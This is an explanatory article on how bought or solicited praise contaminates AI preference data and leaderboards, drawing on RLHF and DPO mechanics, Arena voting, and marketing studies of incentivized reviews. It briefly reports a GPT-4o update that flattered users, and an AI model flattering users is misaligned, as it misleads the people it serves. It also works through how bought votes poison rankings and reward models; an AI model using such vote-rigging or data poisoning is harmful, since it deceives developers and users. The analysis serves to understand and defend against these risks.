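# Incentivized Testimonials as a Contaminant in Human Feedback and Preference Data

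## What is an incentivized testimonial, and how can one get into AI feedback data?

An incentivized testimonial is a favourable rating, review, vote or label from someone who gets, or expects, something in return. The practice is old in marketing, where a restaurant might give a coupon for a five-star review. It matters for artificial intelligence because companies use human judgments to help train and rank AI models. Users press a thumbs-up button under an answer, visitors to public websites vote for the better of two answers, and paid workers label pairs of answers. Anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to reward, selectively request or coordinate these judgments. Feedback that nobody rewarded, requested or coordinated is organic, and standard training and ranking methods mostly treat all feedback as organic.

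Bought praise can also mislead a chatbot that merely reads it. For example, a chatbot asked to recommend a vacuum cleaner may search the web, find fake reviews and repeat them. This is a separate problem from bought praise in feedback data, which is used to train the model towards whatever people praised or to rank models on a leaderboard.

### Five ways to obtain praise

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defines a testimonial as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion or experience of someone who has used the product. Most consumer reviews don't meet that definition, but a review does once the business pays for it or offers an incentive, even if the customer would have written the same words for free.

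Money is only one means of getting favourable judgments, and five cases are worth keeping apart:

1. Payment for any judgment. Everyone who rates an answer gets the same small reward, whatever the rating. The FTC permits the equivalent for product reviews, though a business that hides the incentive may still break the law.
2. Payment only for a favourable judgment. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a form letter to businesses, gives the example of gift cards or discounts only for five-star reviews. The condition can be implicit. A $5 coupon for customers who "tell us how much you loved" a steakhouse implies it well enough.
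3. Selective requests. Nobody gets a reward. The company asks only the people it expects to be pleased, for instance by showing its rating buttons after long, successful chats and at no other time.
4. Coordinated voting by real people. Members of an online forum, or a company's employees, agree to vote for one model. Each uses their own account, with or without pay.
5. Fabricated accounts. One operator votes through many accounts. The FTC lists the varieties in its definition of fake social media influence: bots, accounts with no real person behind them, accounts in a real person's name without that person's consent, and hijacked accounts.

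Only fabricated accounts always involve lying, because the operator passes off one person's choice as the opinions of many. A rater paid for a favourable judgment lies if they prefer the other answer, but not if they would have picked the same one without payment. Coordinated voters may be sincere fans, or they may vote without reading the answers. Nobody has to lie when raters are paid whatever their judgment, or when feedback is requested selectively.

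Even dishonest feedback is hard to identify. The FTC rule against false reviews covers reviewers who misrepresent what happened when they used a product, but not those who misrepresent their opinion by claiming to like it. A vote for answer A over answer B expresses almost nothing but opinion, so nobody can catch a dishonest voter in a false statement of fact.

Selective requests can distort an average even when every rating is honest. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 600 of whom are satisfied. A company that asks all of them will measure 60% satisfaction. If it asks only the 500 who came back the next day, of whom 450 are satisfied, it will measure 90%. According to an article in the National Law Review, asking selectively for product reviews may be unfair or deceptive if it makes the posted reviews substantially more positive than they would otherwise be, but inviting all recent purchasers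 is acceptable, even if the marketer openly hopes for praise. In the chatbot example, the contamination rate (the share of judgments that do not reflect the rater's uninfluenced opinion) is zero, so checking each rating for falsehood would not reveal the distortion.

### A paid label, from the worker to the model

Paid labels have the longest history of the three signals in modern chatbots. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual process. An AI company hires a data vendor, and the two agree on detailed instructions. A worker chats with the model, gets two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale. One early scale had eight points, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B, with no option for a tie. The company then reduces the mark to a single bit, with one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". That bit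 records neither the strength of the preference nor the reason for it. A fairly small contract of about $500,000 might deliver such labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early data.

The worker earns the same whichever answer wins, so the payment is for any judgment. It would start to become payment for a favourable judgment if the vendor gave more work to people who reliably preferred a particular style or model. The platform Yupp paid ordinary users, rather than a vendor's professional workers, to compare AI answers.

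Developers usually use the label for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, they train a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect preference data, the records of which answers people judged better, and use it to train a reward model. This is typically another copy of the language model with a small layer added so that it outputs a single score for any prompt and answer. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The third step needs no human judges because the reward model stands in for the people whose labels trained it, and it will reproduce their preferences, including any that somebody paid for.

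Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Give each competitor a positive strength, *a* for A and *b* for B. Then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

The reward model's score for an answer is the natural logarithm of that answer's strength, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the chosen answers in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

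The size of each adjustment is proportional to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite verdict. If the reward model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning, an honest label for that answer moves the scores with a weight of 0.1, and a bought label for the worse answer moves them back with a weight of 0.9. It therefore takes nine honest labels to balance one bought label. This weighting makes sense when labels are sincere, because surprising evidence should count for more, but it also gives a false label the most influence when the reward model is most confident in the better answer.

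Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs of chosen and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. For each answer, it takes the ratio of the probability that the language model now gives the answer to the probability that the original model gave it. Training raises this ratio for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The logarithm of the ratio, times a constant, serves as the reward, and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the quantity that DPO optimizes. Lambert finds that RLHF with a separate reward model performs slightly better, but developers of leading models still use DPO and its variants because they are much simpler. Under RLHF, developers can test the reward model on sample answers before using it to train the language model, whereas under DPO a bought label affects the language model directly.

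Developers have not disclosed how much human preference data goes into the newest models. AI systems now generate a large share of preference labels, and academic work finds that these labels do about as well as human ones. Frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert.

### A heart, from the user to the model

In-product ratings come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned one such rating into a training signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer and pick a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 or 0 for whether the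 answer got a heart. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart.

The reward model for hearts doesn't use Bradley-Terry because there is no second answer to compare with. In training, the researchers combined it with two conventional reward models, a helpfulness model built on annotators' pairwise labels (weight 0.7) and a safety model (weight 0.3). They tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the hearts model.

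Because hearts are so rare, Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% of the training examples. This is a sensible fix for sparse data, but it multiplies the weight of each heart, relative to an answer without one, by roughly 110. If 5,000 of the 100,000 examples with a heart were bought, they would make up 0.5% of the dataset but 5% of its evidence of what users love, so a contamination rate means little without its denominator. The researchers call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they did no major filtering and kept the adversarial examples. They relied on the safety reward to offset one known bias, users' reluctance to reward a justified refusal. That reward would not counteract paid hearts unless the answers were also unsafe.

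In-product ratings can do harm even when nobody pays for them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and it traced the flattery partly to users' thumbs-up ratings.

### A vote, from the visitor to the ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, runs the best-known public ranking of AI models. Its *FAQ* describes how voting works. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them. The site then immediately reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that do not count, nor do votes in the mode where visitors choose the two models themselves. Visitors may vote as often as they like.

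Arena combines the vote with all the others to find the set of Bradley-Terry strengths that best fits every recorded win and loss. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes on a model before its score goes on the leaderboard. The calculation also reweights the votes so that showing some models more often than others does not bias the scores, but this does not correct for who votes or why.

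Because the models' strengths are estimated jointly, a vote on two other models can also change a model's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues exploit this effect in simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), as do Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues in *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026).

Votes cast to rank models can also become training data. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it shares conversation data with the developer to help improve the model. It also publishes some of its votes, and anyone can download 140,000 of these comparisons. Each record has the form of preference data, with a prompt, two competing models and a winner. Somebody who buys votes to lift a ranking could therefore unintentionally contaminate the training data of a company they have never dealt with.

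Leaderboards usually report strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If D is A's rating minus B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and, turned round,

D = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

where P is A's win rate against B. A win rate of 50% means a gap of zero, and a win rate of 75% means a gap of 191 points. The name is slightly misleading. Arena did start with true Elo, in which each new game updates the ratings and recent games weigh more, but announced a move to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 because most AI models, unlike chess players, do not change from game to game. As Fleisig and colleagues point out, only the Elo range of numbers has survived. The switch gave steadier ratings. It also means that a burst of bought votes no longer fades with age: each keeps its full weight for as long as it stays in the data, and only further honest votes dilute it.

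### Why bought praise differs from noise

Human judgments are already noisy. People misread, click the wrong button or choose at random between two answers they didn't finish reading. A large enough dataset will absorb these errors, but it won't absorb bought votes in the same way, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Let *p* be the true win rate of a model against some rival, and *e* the contamination rate, the share of votes in that pairing that are not sincere. If the contamination consists of random flips, in which a vote meant for one side goes to the other, the recorded win rate is

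(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

If it consists of bought votes, which all go to the model, the recorded win rate is

(1 − e)p + e

Two equally good models would split 1,000 clean votes 500 to 500. If 5% of the votes are flipped at random, about 25 change in each direction and the count stays the same. If 50 votes are instead bought for one model, the other 950 split 475 to 475, and that model wins 525 to 475. Its recorded win rate of 0.525 puts it 17 Elo points ahead of an equally good model.

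| True win rate | With 5% random flips | With 5% bought votes | Elo change from flips | Elo change from bought votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.2875 | +22 | +33 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0 | +17 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.7625 | −22 | +12 |

Random flips pull every win rate towards one half. They make a strong model look weaker and a weak model look stronger, but they never put the worse model of a pair ahead as long as fewer than half the votes are flipped. Bought votes always favor the model they were bought for, so they can put a worse model ahead. They help a weak model most, because a strong one would have won most of those votes anyway. If 5% of votes are bought, a model that truly wins only 47.4% of the time, about 18 Elo points behind its rival, appears tied with it.

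More data does not remove a bought lead, and it makes the lead look more credible. With 1,000 votes on an even match, chance alone can move the recorded win rate by about three percentage points either way, so a bought lead of 2.5 points falls within the margin of error. With 10,000 votes at the same contamination rate, the margin shrinks to one point, and the same lead would appear statistically significant on the leaderboard.

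Correcting for noise can also make the estimate worse. An analyst who knew that 5% of the votes were bad, but took them for random flips and solved the flip formula for *p*, would get (0.525 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 0.528, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.525. Some variants of DPO allow for mislabelled data. Conservative DPO, as Lambert describes it, assumes that a set percentage of the labels is wrong, but knowing the percentage is not enough if the errors all favour the same side.

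These formulas apply to fabricated accounts, coordinated voters who ignore the answers, and raters who sell their vote whatever they think. They assume the voters can recognise the model they are supposed to favour, which is harder on a site that hides the names. They do not apply to selective requests, where *e* is zero and the choice of whom to ask changes *p*.

On a leaderboard, the damage in the even match is limited to 17 points, but training can enlarge it. A win rate of 0.525 corresponds to a difference of 0.1 between two reward scores, where the true difference is zero. In the standard derivation that Lambert sets out, ideal RLHF training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the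 odds by 2.7, so two styles of answer that were equally likely before training would end up at 73% and 27%. Real training runs stop short of this ideal, and the figure depends heavily on β. The bought labels also have to favour something recognisable in the text, such as length, tone or formatting, because the reward model isn't given the name of the model that wrote the answer. If they do, 5% contamination that is barely visible in the data can make the favoured style the model's usual way of answering. Random flips at the same rate would have left the two scores equal, so training would have had no difference to enlarge.

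## How does a reward change what an honest reviewer says?

Many rewarded reviewers get a coupon or a free product for writing a review but may write what they like, so calculations that assume bought verdicts don't describe them. AI labellers are likewise paid whatever judgment they give. Marketing researchers have run experiments on this kind of reward for over a decade, and their results seem to conflict. Students who expected payment wrote warmer reviews of their dining hall, while Airbnb guests gave lower ratings on average when the company offered them a coupon.

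### A reward can warm the writing

Kaitlin Woolley, a marketing researcher at Cornell University, got the idea for her experiments after hearing a conference speaker argue that incentives make reviews more accurate because they bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. Woolley suspected that incentives could also add bias by changing what people write. She and Marissa Sharif of the University of Pennsylvania tested this in seven controlled experiments, reported in *Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing* (2021).

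*Incentivized product reviews* (Fleischman, 2021) describes how participants reviewed things like a video streaming service or a recent fast-food meal, some with an incentive and some without. The incentive was either $0.20 or $1.00, according to *Why It's Wise to Pay Customers to Write Reviews* (El-Shamandi Ahmed and Jeon, 2022), an interview with the two researchers. Two language-processing programs and human judges then compared the positive and negative emotion in each review. Participants with an incentive wrote more positive reviews and enjoyed writing them more.

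The dining-hall experiment provides the clearest measurement. All the students were paid, but only half knew before writing that they would be, and their reviews were 55% more positive. Since both groups were paid, the difference must come from expecting the reward while writing. The 55% measures the balance of emotion in the text and doesn't convert into star ratings. For example, if the average review from students who didn't expect payment had four more positive than negative words per hundred, a 55% increase would make it about six.

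Woolley and Sharif's explanation for the result is that the pleasure of a reward spreads to the task that earns it, and a reviewer who enjoys the task writes more warmly about the product. The reviewer doesn't have to lie or even notice the change. In 2025, Woolley told Retail Dive that many people can't separate their good experience with the incentive from their view of the product, and that the incentive affects the rating as well as the text.

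If this account is right, the effect should shrink when the reward gives less pleasure or has less to do with reviewing. In the fourth experiment, the effect was indeed weaker when the incentive was less directly tied to writing the review, as when people are paid for taking part in a study. In the fifth, participants reviewed a popular breakfast cereal, and payment did not produce positive reviews from those who had first read negative information about the company. The effect should also be larger for $5.00 than for $0.05, because the larger reward is more exciting, but the researchers did not systematically compare amounts.

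In the 2021 experiments, the effect appeared with both financial and non-financial incentives. Woolley later told Retail Dive that some businesses could offer reviewers exclusive information or a higher status, as rewards that don't directly affect ratings. It's uncertain whether these would avoid the effect, because they are pleasant too, and the transfer of feeling should apply to them unless they are only loosely tied to the review.

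### A reward can also bring in less satisfied people

Woolley and Sharif's participants wrote a review whether or not they expected a reward. Outside the laboratory, most customers never write one, and a reward changes who does. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses a large experiment that Airbnb ran to test this between April 2014 and May 2016.

The experiment covered 654,868 listings that had a booking but no reviews. Airbnb emailed guests who had not left a review within about eight or nine days of checking out. Guests of a randomly chosen half of the listings got an ordinary reminder, while the others got a reminder that also offered a $25 coupon for a review, whatever its rating. The coupon was valid for a year on stays costing at least $75.

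The coupon offer raised the review rate from 24.19% to 37.05%, an increase of 53%. Guests left more reviews at every star level, but the average rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The gap between the extra reviews and the control group's is larger than the drop in the average, because the 4.41 also includes guests who would have reviewed without a coupon. Fradkin and Holtz assume in part of their analysis that the coupon left those guests' ratings unchanged. Under that assumption, we can isolate the extra reviews by subtracting the control group's review rate at each star level from the coupon group's. The extra reviews average about 4.28 stars, and 49% give five stars, compared with 63% in the control group.

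Fradkin and Holtz found no sign that the coupon-takers were harsher critics. Reviewers in the two groups showed no significant difference in how often they had given five stars on earlier trips. The coupon did attract people on tighter budgets, whose trips were shorter and cheaper. The most likely explanation for the lower ratings is that guests with middling stays don't usually bother to review, though the data aren't enough to confirm this. The researchers' only direct sign of a bad stay was a complaint to Airbnb. Complaints were equally common among reviewed trips in both groups, but only about 1% of trips led to one.

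The experiment also contains a trace of the effect that Woolley and Sharif found. When Fradkin and Holtz compared reviews with the same number of stars, the incentivized ones corresponded to worse stays. A four-star review written for a coupon, in other words, described a worse experience than a four-star review written for nothing. Both effects can be put in one formula:

average rating = *Q* + *L*

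where *Q* is the average rating that the people who review would have given without a reward, and *L* is the lift that the reward adds. When everyone writes a review and chance decides who expects a reward, as in the dining hall, *Q* is the same in both groups and the difference is *L*. On Airbnb the coupon lowered *Q* by bringing in less satisfied guests, and it apparently raised *L* as well. The drop of 0.07 stars is the sum of the two changes. An average can therefore fall, and look more honest, while the individual ratings in it become more inflated.

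Evidence from another site supports the selection explanation. In *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews*, Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021) found that incentivized ratings on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers, were less extreme than voluntary ones. In a randomized experiment, they also found that a relatively high payment and an appeal to help others each reduced the share of extreme ratings. Without a reward, people with moderate opinions have little reason to share them.

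But selection can also push ratings up. Khern-am-nuai, Kannan and Ghasemkhani (2018), in *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform*, studied a review site that suddenly began paying reviewers, using Amazon as a comparison. The site's reviews became significantly more positive and lower in quality, and a disproportionate number were about products that already had high ratings. Airbnb guests could earn their coupon only by reviewing a particular stay, but this site paid by the number of reviews, which left people free to write about whatever they liked most or found easiest to praise.

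Design differences like this one explain much of the disagreement in the field. *Rewards That Speak*, which includes a systematic review of 32 studies from 2012 to 2025, attributes the inconsistent findings to differences in whom researchers study, when and what they measure, and which discipline they work in.

### More representative ratings did not help Airbnb's market

Airbnb's coupon made its reviews more representative, since people with middling stays became more likely to write one. Fradkin and Holtz did not find that this helped future guests choose better. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group had slightly more bookings but shorter stays, and neither total nights nor revenue changed measurably. The researchers estimate that a review induced by the coupon raised a listing's bookings by 9.1%, mainly because searchers could see that the listing had a review at all.

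Later guests were, if anything, less satisfied. Complaints did not change, but people who stayed at coupon-group listings booked about 1.4% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year. Fradkin and Holtz attribute this partly to the inflated ratings, which were a poorer guide to the quality of a stay. They estimate that the programme cost about $250,000.

Three features of Airbnb limited what one extra review could do. Most listings soon got a review anyway, and the coupon brought the typical first review forward by only six days. Each listing could take only one booking a night, so extra interest could not always lead to extra sales. And Airbnb showed a star rating only after three reviews, as an average rounded to the nearest half star, which usually hid a shift of 0.07 stars. An AI leaderboard that ranks models by single Elo points would reveal a shift that small, so Airbnb's null result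 is weak evidence that rewards would be harmless there.

### Rewards from the seller

Airbnb paid for the coupon, so guests owed the host nothing for it. An earlier version of the Airbnb paper, *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021), contrasts this with a rebate from the seller, which the buyer may reciprocate with a better review. Cabral and Li tested seller rebates in field experiments on eBay, reported in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* (2015). Offering buyers a rebate for leaving feedback drew more positive feedback, which benefited the seller at the expense of other consumers.

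Park, Shin and Xie (2021) found more positive reviews when the incentive came from the seller than when it came from the platform, as cited in Zhao's dissertation, *Essays on the Impact of Electronic Word-of-Mouth Dynamics on Consumer Behavior* (2022).

Paying for feedback can nevertheless tell buyers something true. Li, Tadelis and Zhou studied rebates on the Chinese marketplace Taobao in *Buying Reputation as a Signal of Quality* (2020), and found that a seller's decision to offer one can itself signal quality. The reason is that honest feedback is worth more to a good seller. Suppose a rebate costs $1, a favourable review earns the seller $3 in later profit, and an unfavourable one loses $3. A seller who pleases 90% of buyers gains

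0.9 × $3 − 0.1 × $3 − $1 = $1.40

per review. A seller who pleases only half of them loses $1 per review and won't offer the rebate. A buyer who sees the offer can infer that the seller expects good reviews.

This signal depends on reviewers staying honest, and Cabral and Li's result gives a reason to doubt that they will. If the rebate persuades half of the disappointed buyers to leave a favourable review, the poor seller gets 75% favourable reviews and makes $0.50 per review. Both sellers then offer the rebate, so buyers can't use it to tell them apart. If the seller pays only for favourable reviews, the signal fails completely, since every review the poor seller pays for brings in $3 and costs $1.

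A reviewer may also praise a product in the hope of getting the next one free. Bazaarvoice, which manages reviews for the cosmetics chain Sephora, told Retail Dive that reviewers can leave a low rating without losing their chance to join another campaign, but this removes the motive only if reviewers believe it. No experiment described here separates this hope from gratitude or good mood, and in most reward schemes all three would push ratings in the same direction.

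### Free products on Amazon: fuller text, lower stars

Amazon's Vine programme is set up to weaken reviewers' gratitude towards the seller and their hope of another gift. Sellers supply free products, Amazon passes them to reviewers and labels the resulting reviews, and sellers and reviewers may not contact each other directly. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?* compares Vine reviews with other Amazon reviews posted up to August 2015. Its sample includes 650,488 Vine reviews by 9,256 people. The analysis controls for the reviewer and the product, so it relies on people who wrote both kinds of review and products that received both.

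Vine reviews were better written by two measures. They were more coherent, meaning each sentence followed more closely from the one before, and contained roughly 8% more words about the product's features. The gain in coherence was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation on one coherence score and much less on another. The paper's explanation is that people with a free product treat the review as a performance for an audience. They may also put in more effort to make up for the "free product" label, which makes them look less impartial.

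An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supports the claim that the reward itself improves the text. Researchers paid participants $0.30 to watch a YouTube product review and answer questions, then invited them to write their own review and offered half of them another $0.50 for it. Across 2,326 completed responses, the paid reviews were again more coherent and somewhat more detailed, though the evidence on detail was weaker.

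The paper recommends keeping the text of incentivized reviews but leaving their stars out of the average, because the stars are "likely biased". It bases this on earlier research that found inflated ratings, but in its own data Vine ratings were lower than the others. Among people who wrote both Vine and other reviews, 40% of Vine reviews gave five stars, compared with 53% of the others. The published percentages give averages of 4.08 stars for Vine reviews and 4.23 for the rest. Yet a sentiment program classed 90% of the Vine texts as positive, compared with 86% of the others.

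These are raw averages that don't adjust for differences between the products. Buyers choose their products and tend to review the ones they feel strongly about, whereas Vine reviewers must review everything they accept. That could lower Vine's average stars even if each free product made its reviewer a little kinder. So the Vine data don't show that a free product inflates stars, but they do show that stars and text can move in opposite directions in the same reviews. This matters for AI feedback because a thumbs-up or a vote includes no text.

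### How paid reviews affect later, unpaid ones

Amazon shoppers can read earlier reviews before they write their own, so an incentivized review may influence reviewers who received no incentive. Zhao and Michael Trusov looked for this effect among beauty products on Amazon, using reviews posted up to July 2014. They identified incentivized reviews by phrases such as "I received the product for free". These averaged 4.30 stars, compared with 4.15 for organic reviews. After a product's first incentivized review, its organic ratings fell, and this effect lasted about 50 days before fading.

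Sellers might turn to incentives when they expect bad ratings, which would produce the same pattern. To account for this, Zhao matched 532 products that had incentivized reviews with similar products that had none, and still found that organic ratings fell. They did not fall after organic reviews that were similarly long and positive, so the disclosure seems to be responsible. The fall also did not depend on the praise attracting the wrong customers, because organic ratings were lower even within five days of the incentivized review, when many of the people posting must have bought the product before that review appeared.

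In a laboratory experiment on the effect of disclosure, Zhao asked 257 people to imagine they had bought a Bluetooth speaker that worked either well or badly. Each read one positive review, with or without a line disclosing that the reviewer got the speaker free. Those who saw the disclosure rated the speaker lower, at 4.00 rather than 4.44 on a seven-point scale, whether their own had worked well or badly. They also gave it fewer stars, 2.91 against 3.09, but that difference was smaller and only marginally significant. They were no less willing to post a review. They found the review they had read less credible, and Zhao concludes that people mark a product down to correct for praise they distrust.

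If incentivized reviews depress organic ratings, banning them should bring those ratings back up. Amazon made it possible to test this in October 2016, when it banned reviews that sellers had rewarded and deleted existing ones that disclosed a reward. In *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?*, Park, Aziz and Lee trained a language model to identify incentivized reviews and found that they had made up only 0.3% of the total. They then followed products for which at least 10% of reviews had been incentivized, and compared the organic reviews with those of similar products that had never used incentives.

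In the first eight weeks, the formerly incentivized products got about 20% more organic reviews, and readers found the reviews more helpful. These gains faded. The reviews also became 28% shorter and more negative in tone, and stayed that way. Star ratings did not change significantly at first, but over 16 weeks they were 0.08 stars lower than expected, whereas Zhao's result would have predicted a rise.

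The two findings may be compatible. Zhao also found that later reviewers tend to rate in line with a product's existing average, so a high average raises new ratings. Deleting a product's paid reviews would remove the disclosures that annoyed people, but it would also remove many of the high ratings that later reviewers were following. If the annoyance lasts only 50 days, any caused by older paid reviews should have faded by the time of the ban. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, and neither study observed what reviewers had read.

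Payment can also change what the same person writes later without pay. Park and colleagues cite Qiao and colleagues (2020), who found that people who had received incentives later wrote shorter and more positive unpaid reviews. Deleting every rewarded review from a dataset would therefore leave some of the reward's effects behind. On Arena, rewarded reviews should influence other people less, because visitors see no earlier verdicts on the answers they judge, but a reward could still affect the same person's later judgments.

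### Ratings can rise without any reward

All these studies compare rewarded reviews with organic ones, but organic reviews are not a neutral standard. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) use the term *reputation inflation* for ratings that rise over time without a matching rise in quality, which can happen even when nobody is paid to review. If a low rating would hurt a seller's business, a considerate customer may round up. Once enough customers do so, four stars looks like a complaint, and the next customer has to give five to avoid hurting the seller.

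Fradkin and Holtz list reputation inflation among several reasons why unpaid reviews lean positive. Satisfied customers are more likely to post, people with moderate experiences tend not to, and buyers and sellers who rate each other return favours or fear retaliation. Other forces lower ratings, and on Amazon a product's ratings tend to fall as its reviews accumulate. A rising average is therefore poor evidence of bought praise, which can also be present when the average is stable.

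Thumbs-up ratings for a chatbot can inflate in the same way, since nothing stops every answer from getting one. Votes between two answers can't all rise together, because one side's win is the other's loss. A general good mood should cancel out for a similar reason. If a reward makes a rater like both answers more, multiplying both strengths in the Bradley-Terry formula by the same factor *k*, the probability that A wins is

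ka / (ka + kb) = a / (a + b)

which is what it was before. This is a deduction from the formula, and it assumes that the reward favours neither answer. A reward that changes who votes, or that gives voters a reason to please one side, does not cancel. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Direction of bias in ratings of a single item | Evidence | Expected bias in votes between two unnamed answers |
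|---|---|---|---|
| Mood: pleasure in the reward spreads to the review | Upwards, unless the reviewer dislikes the company or the reward has little to do with reviewing | Woolley and Sharif's seven experiments | None, if both answers benefit equally |
| Reciprocity: the reviewer returns a favour | Upwards, if the reward comes from the seller | Cabral and Li's eBay experiments | None, unless the rater recognises the payer's answer |
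| Hope of further rewards: the reviewer tries to please whoever hands them out | Upwards if the payer wants praise; towards more careful work if the payer checks quality | No experiment isolating it; the better text of Vine reviews fits the second case | Towards whatever the rater thinks the payer prefers |
| Selection: the reward changes who reviews, and what they choose to review | Downwards or towards the middle if it draws in people with moderate experiences; upwards if reviewers choose what to review and pick favourites | Fradkin and Holtz and Marinescu and colleagues for the first case; Khern-am-nuai and colleagues for the second | Towards the tastes of the people whom the reward attracts |

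## Why do sellers buy praise, and have disclosure rules and bans stopped them?

A reward with no conditions can raise or lower ratings, so a seller who wants five stars has a reason to pay only for five-star reviews. Amazon sellers do this in private Facebook groups, where they ask members to buy a product and refund the price once a five-star review appears. Sales then rise for at least a few weeks. Neither disclosure nor Amazon's ban on incentivized reviews has stopped sellers from buying praise, and it is too early to tell whether newer laws will.

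### What a bought review costs and earns

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied these Facebook groups. The paper is also the first chapter of He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023). Because the reviewer orders the product, the review gets Amazon's "verified purchase" tag. For about 15% of products, the seller paid a commission, averaging $6.24, on top of the refund.

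The refund costs the seller less than it seems to, since Amazon also passes on the reviewer's payment, minus a commission. The seller loses the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission, the sales tax and PayPal's fee. Let *P* be the price, *m* the share of the price left after production costs, *t* the tax rate, *f* PayPal's fee and *c* Amazon's commission. Then, if the seller pays nothing beyond the refund,

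cost of one fake review = P(1 − m + t + f + c)

profit on one ordinary sale = P(m − c)

Dividing the first by the second gives the number of extra sales that would pay for the review:

break-even sales = (1 − m + t + f + c) / (m − c)

The calculation in He assumes a 6.56% tax rate, a 2.9% PayPal fee and an 8% Amazon commission. Suppose two products both sell for $25. If the first costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40 and an ordinary sale earns $8, so 2.4 extra sales cover the cost of the review. If the second costs $20 to make, the review costs $24.40 and a sale earns only $3, so the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. Fake reviews are therefore a better investment for the product that costs less to make, which may well be the worse one. According to He, many cheap imports have such large margins that roughly one extra sale is enough.

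The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it suggests why Amazon sellers are unlikely to buy bad reviews of their rivals' products. They would have to pay full price for the rival's product, and many other competitors would share the benefit. A voter on an AI leaderboard doesn't have to buy anything, so neither deterrent would apply.

Higher ratings go with higher sales. Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, analysed Amazon data from 2016 and 2017. When a product's average rating rose by one star, its sales rank was typically about 38% lower (a lower rank means more sales). This is a correlation, and an improvement in the product could raise both ratings and sales.

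### Which sellers buy

Before researchers watched the Facebook groups, they had to infer fake reviews from indirect evidence. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. The two sites attract different travellers, so a gap between a hotel's ratings doesn't prove cheating. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap was wider for hotels with more to gain from cheating.

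"Promotional Reviews: An Empirical Investigation of Online Review Manipulation" argues that small owners have the strongest motive to fake reviews. The owner of a single hotel keeps the profit and has less to lose if caught. In a larger group, a fake review helps one hotel, but exposure can hurt them all. After an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, for example, TripAdvisor posted a warning about that hotel and removed reviews from others in its group.

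The ratings fit this argument. Relative to Expedia, the share of five-star reviews on TripAdvisor was 2.4 percentage points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points lower for hotels whose owner had several hotels. For an average hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, the two effects together give an independent hotel with a small owner about seven more five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. Hotels also seem to post fake negative reviews of their neighbours. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more one- and two-star reviews than an isolated hotel.

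Mayzlin and colleagues could measure only differences between types of hotel, so these figures leave out any faking common to all types. TripAdvisor users may also like independent hotels more than Expedia users do. But taste is less likely to explain the effect of ownership, because guests can rarely tell who owns a chain hotel, let alone who owns the hotel next door.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the review site Yelp's filter as an indicator of fraud. The filter had flagged about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious, and these were more extreme than the rest. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious reviews if they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to have them, and restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious unfavourable reviews. The filter can catch honest reviews and miss fake ones, so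 the true share of fakes may differ from 16%. However, businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting showed a similar pattern.

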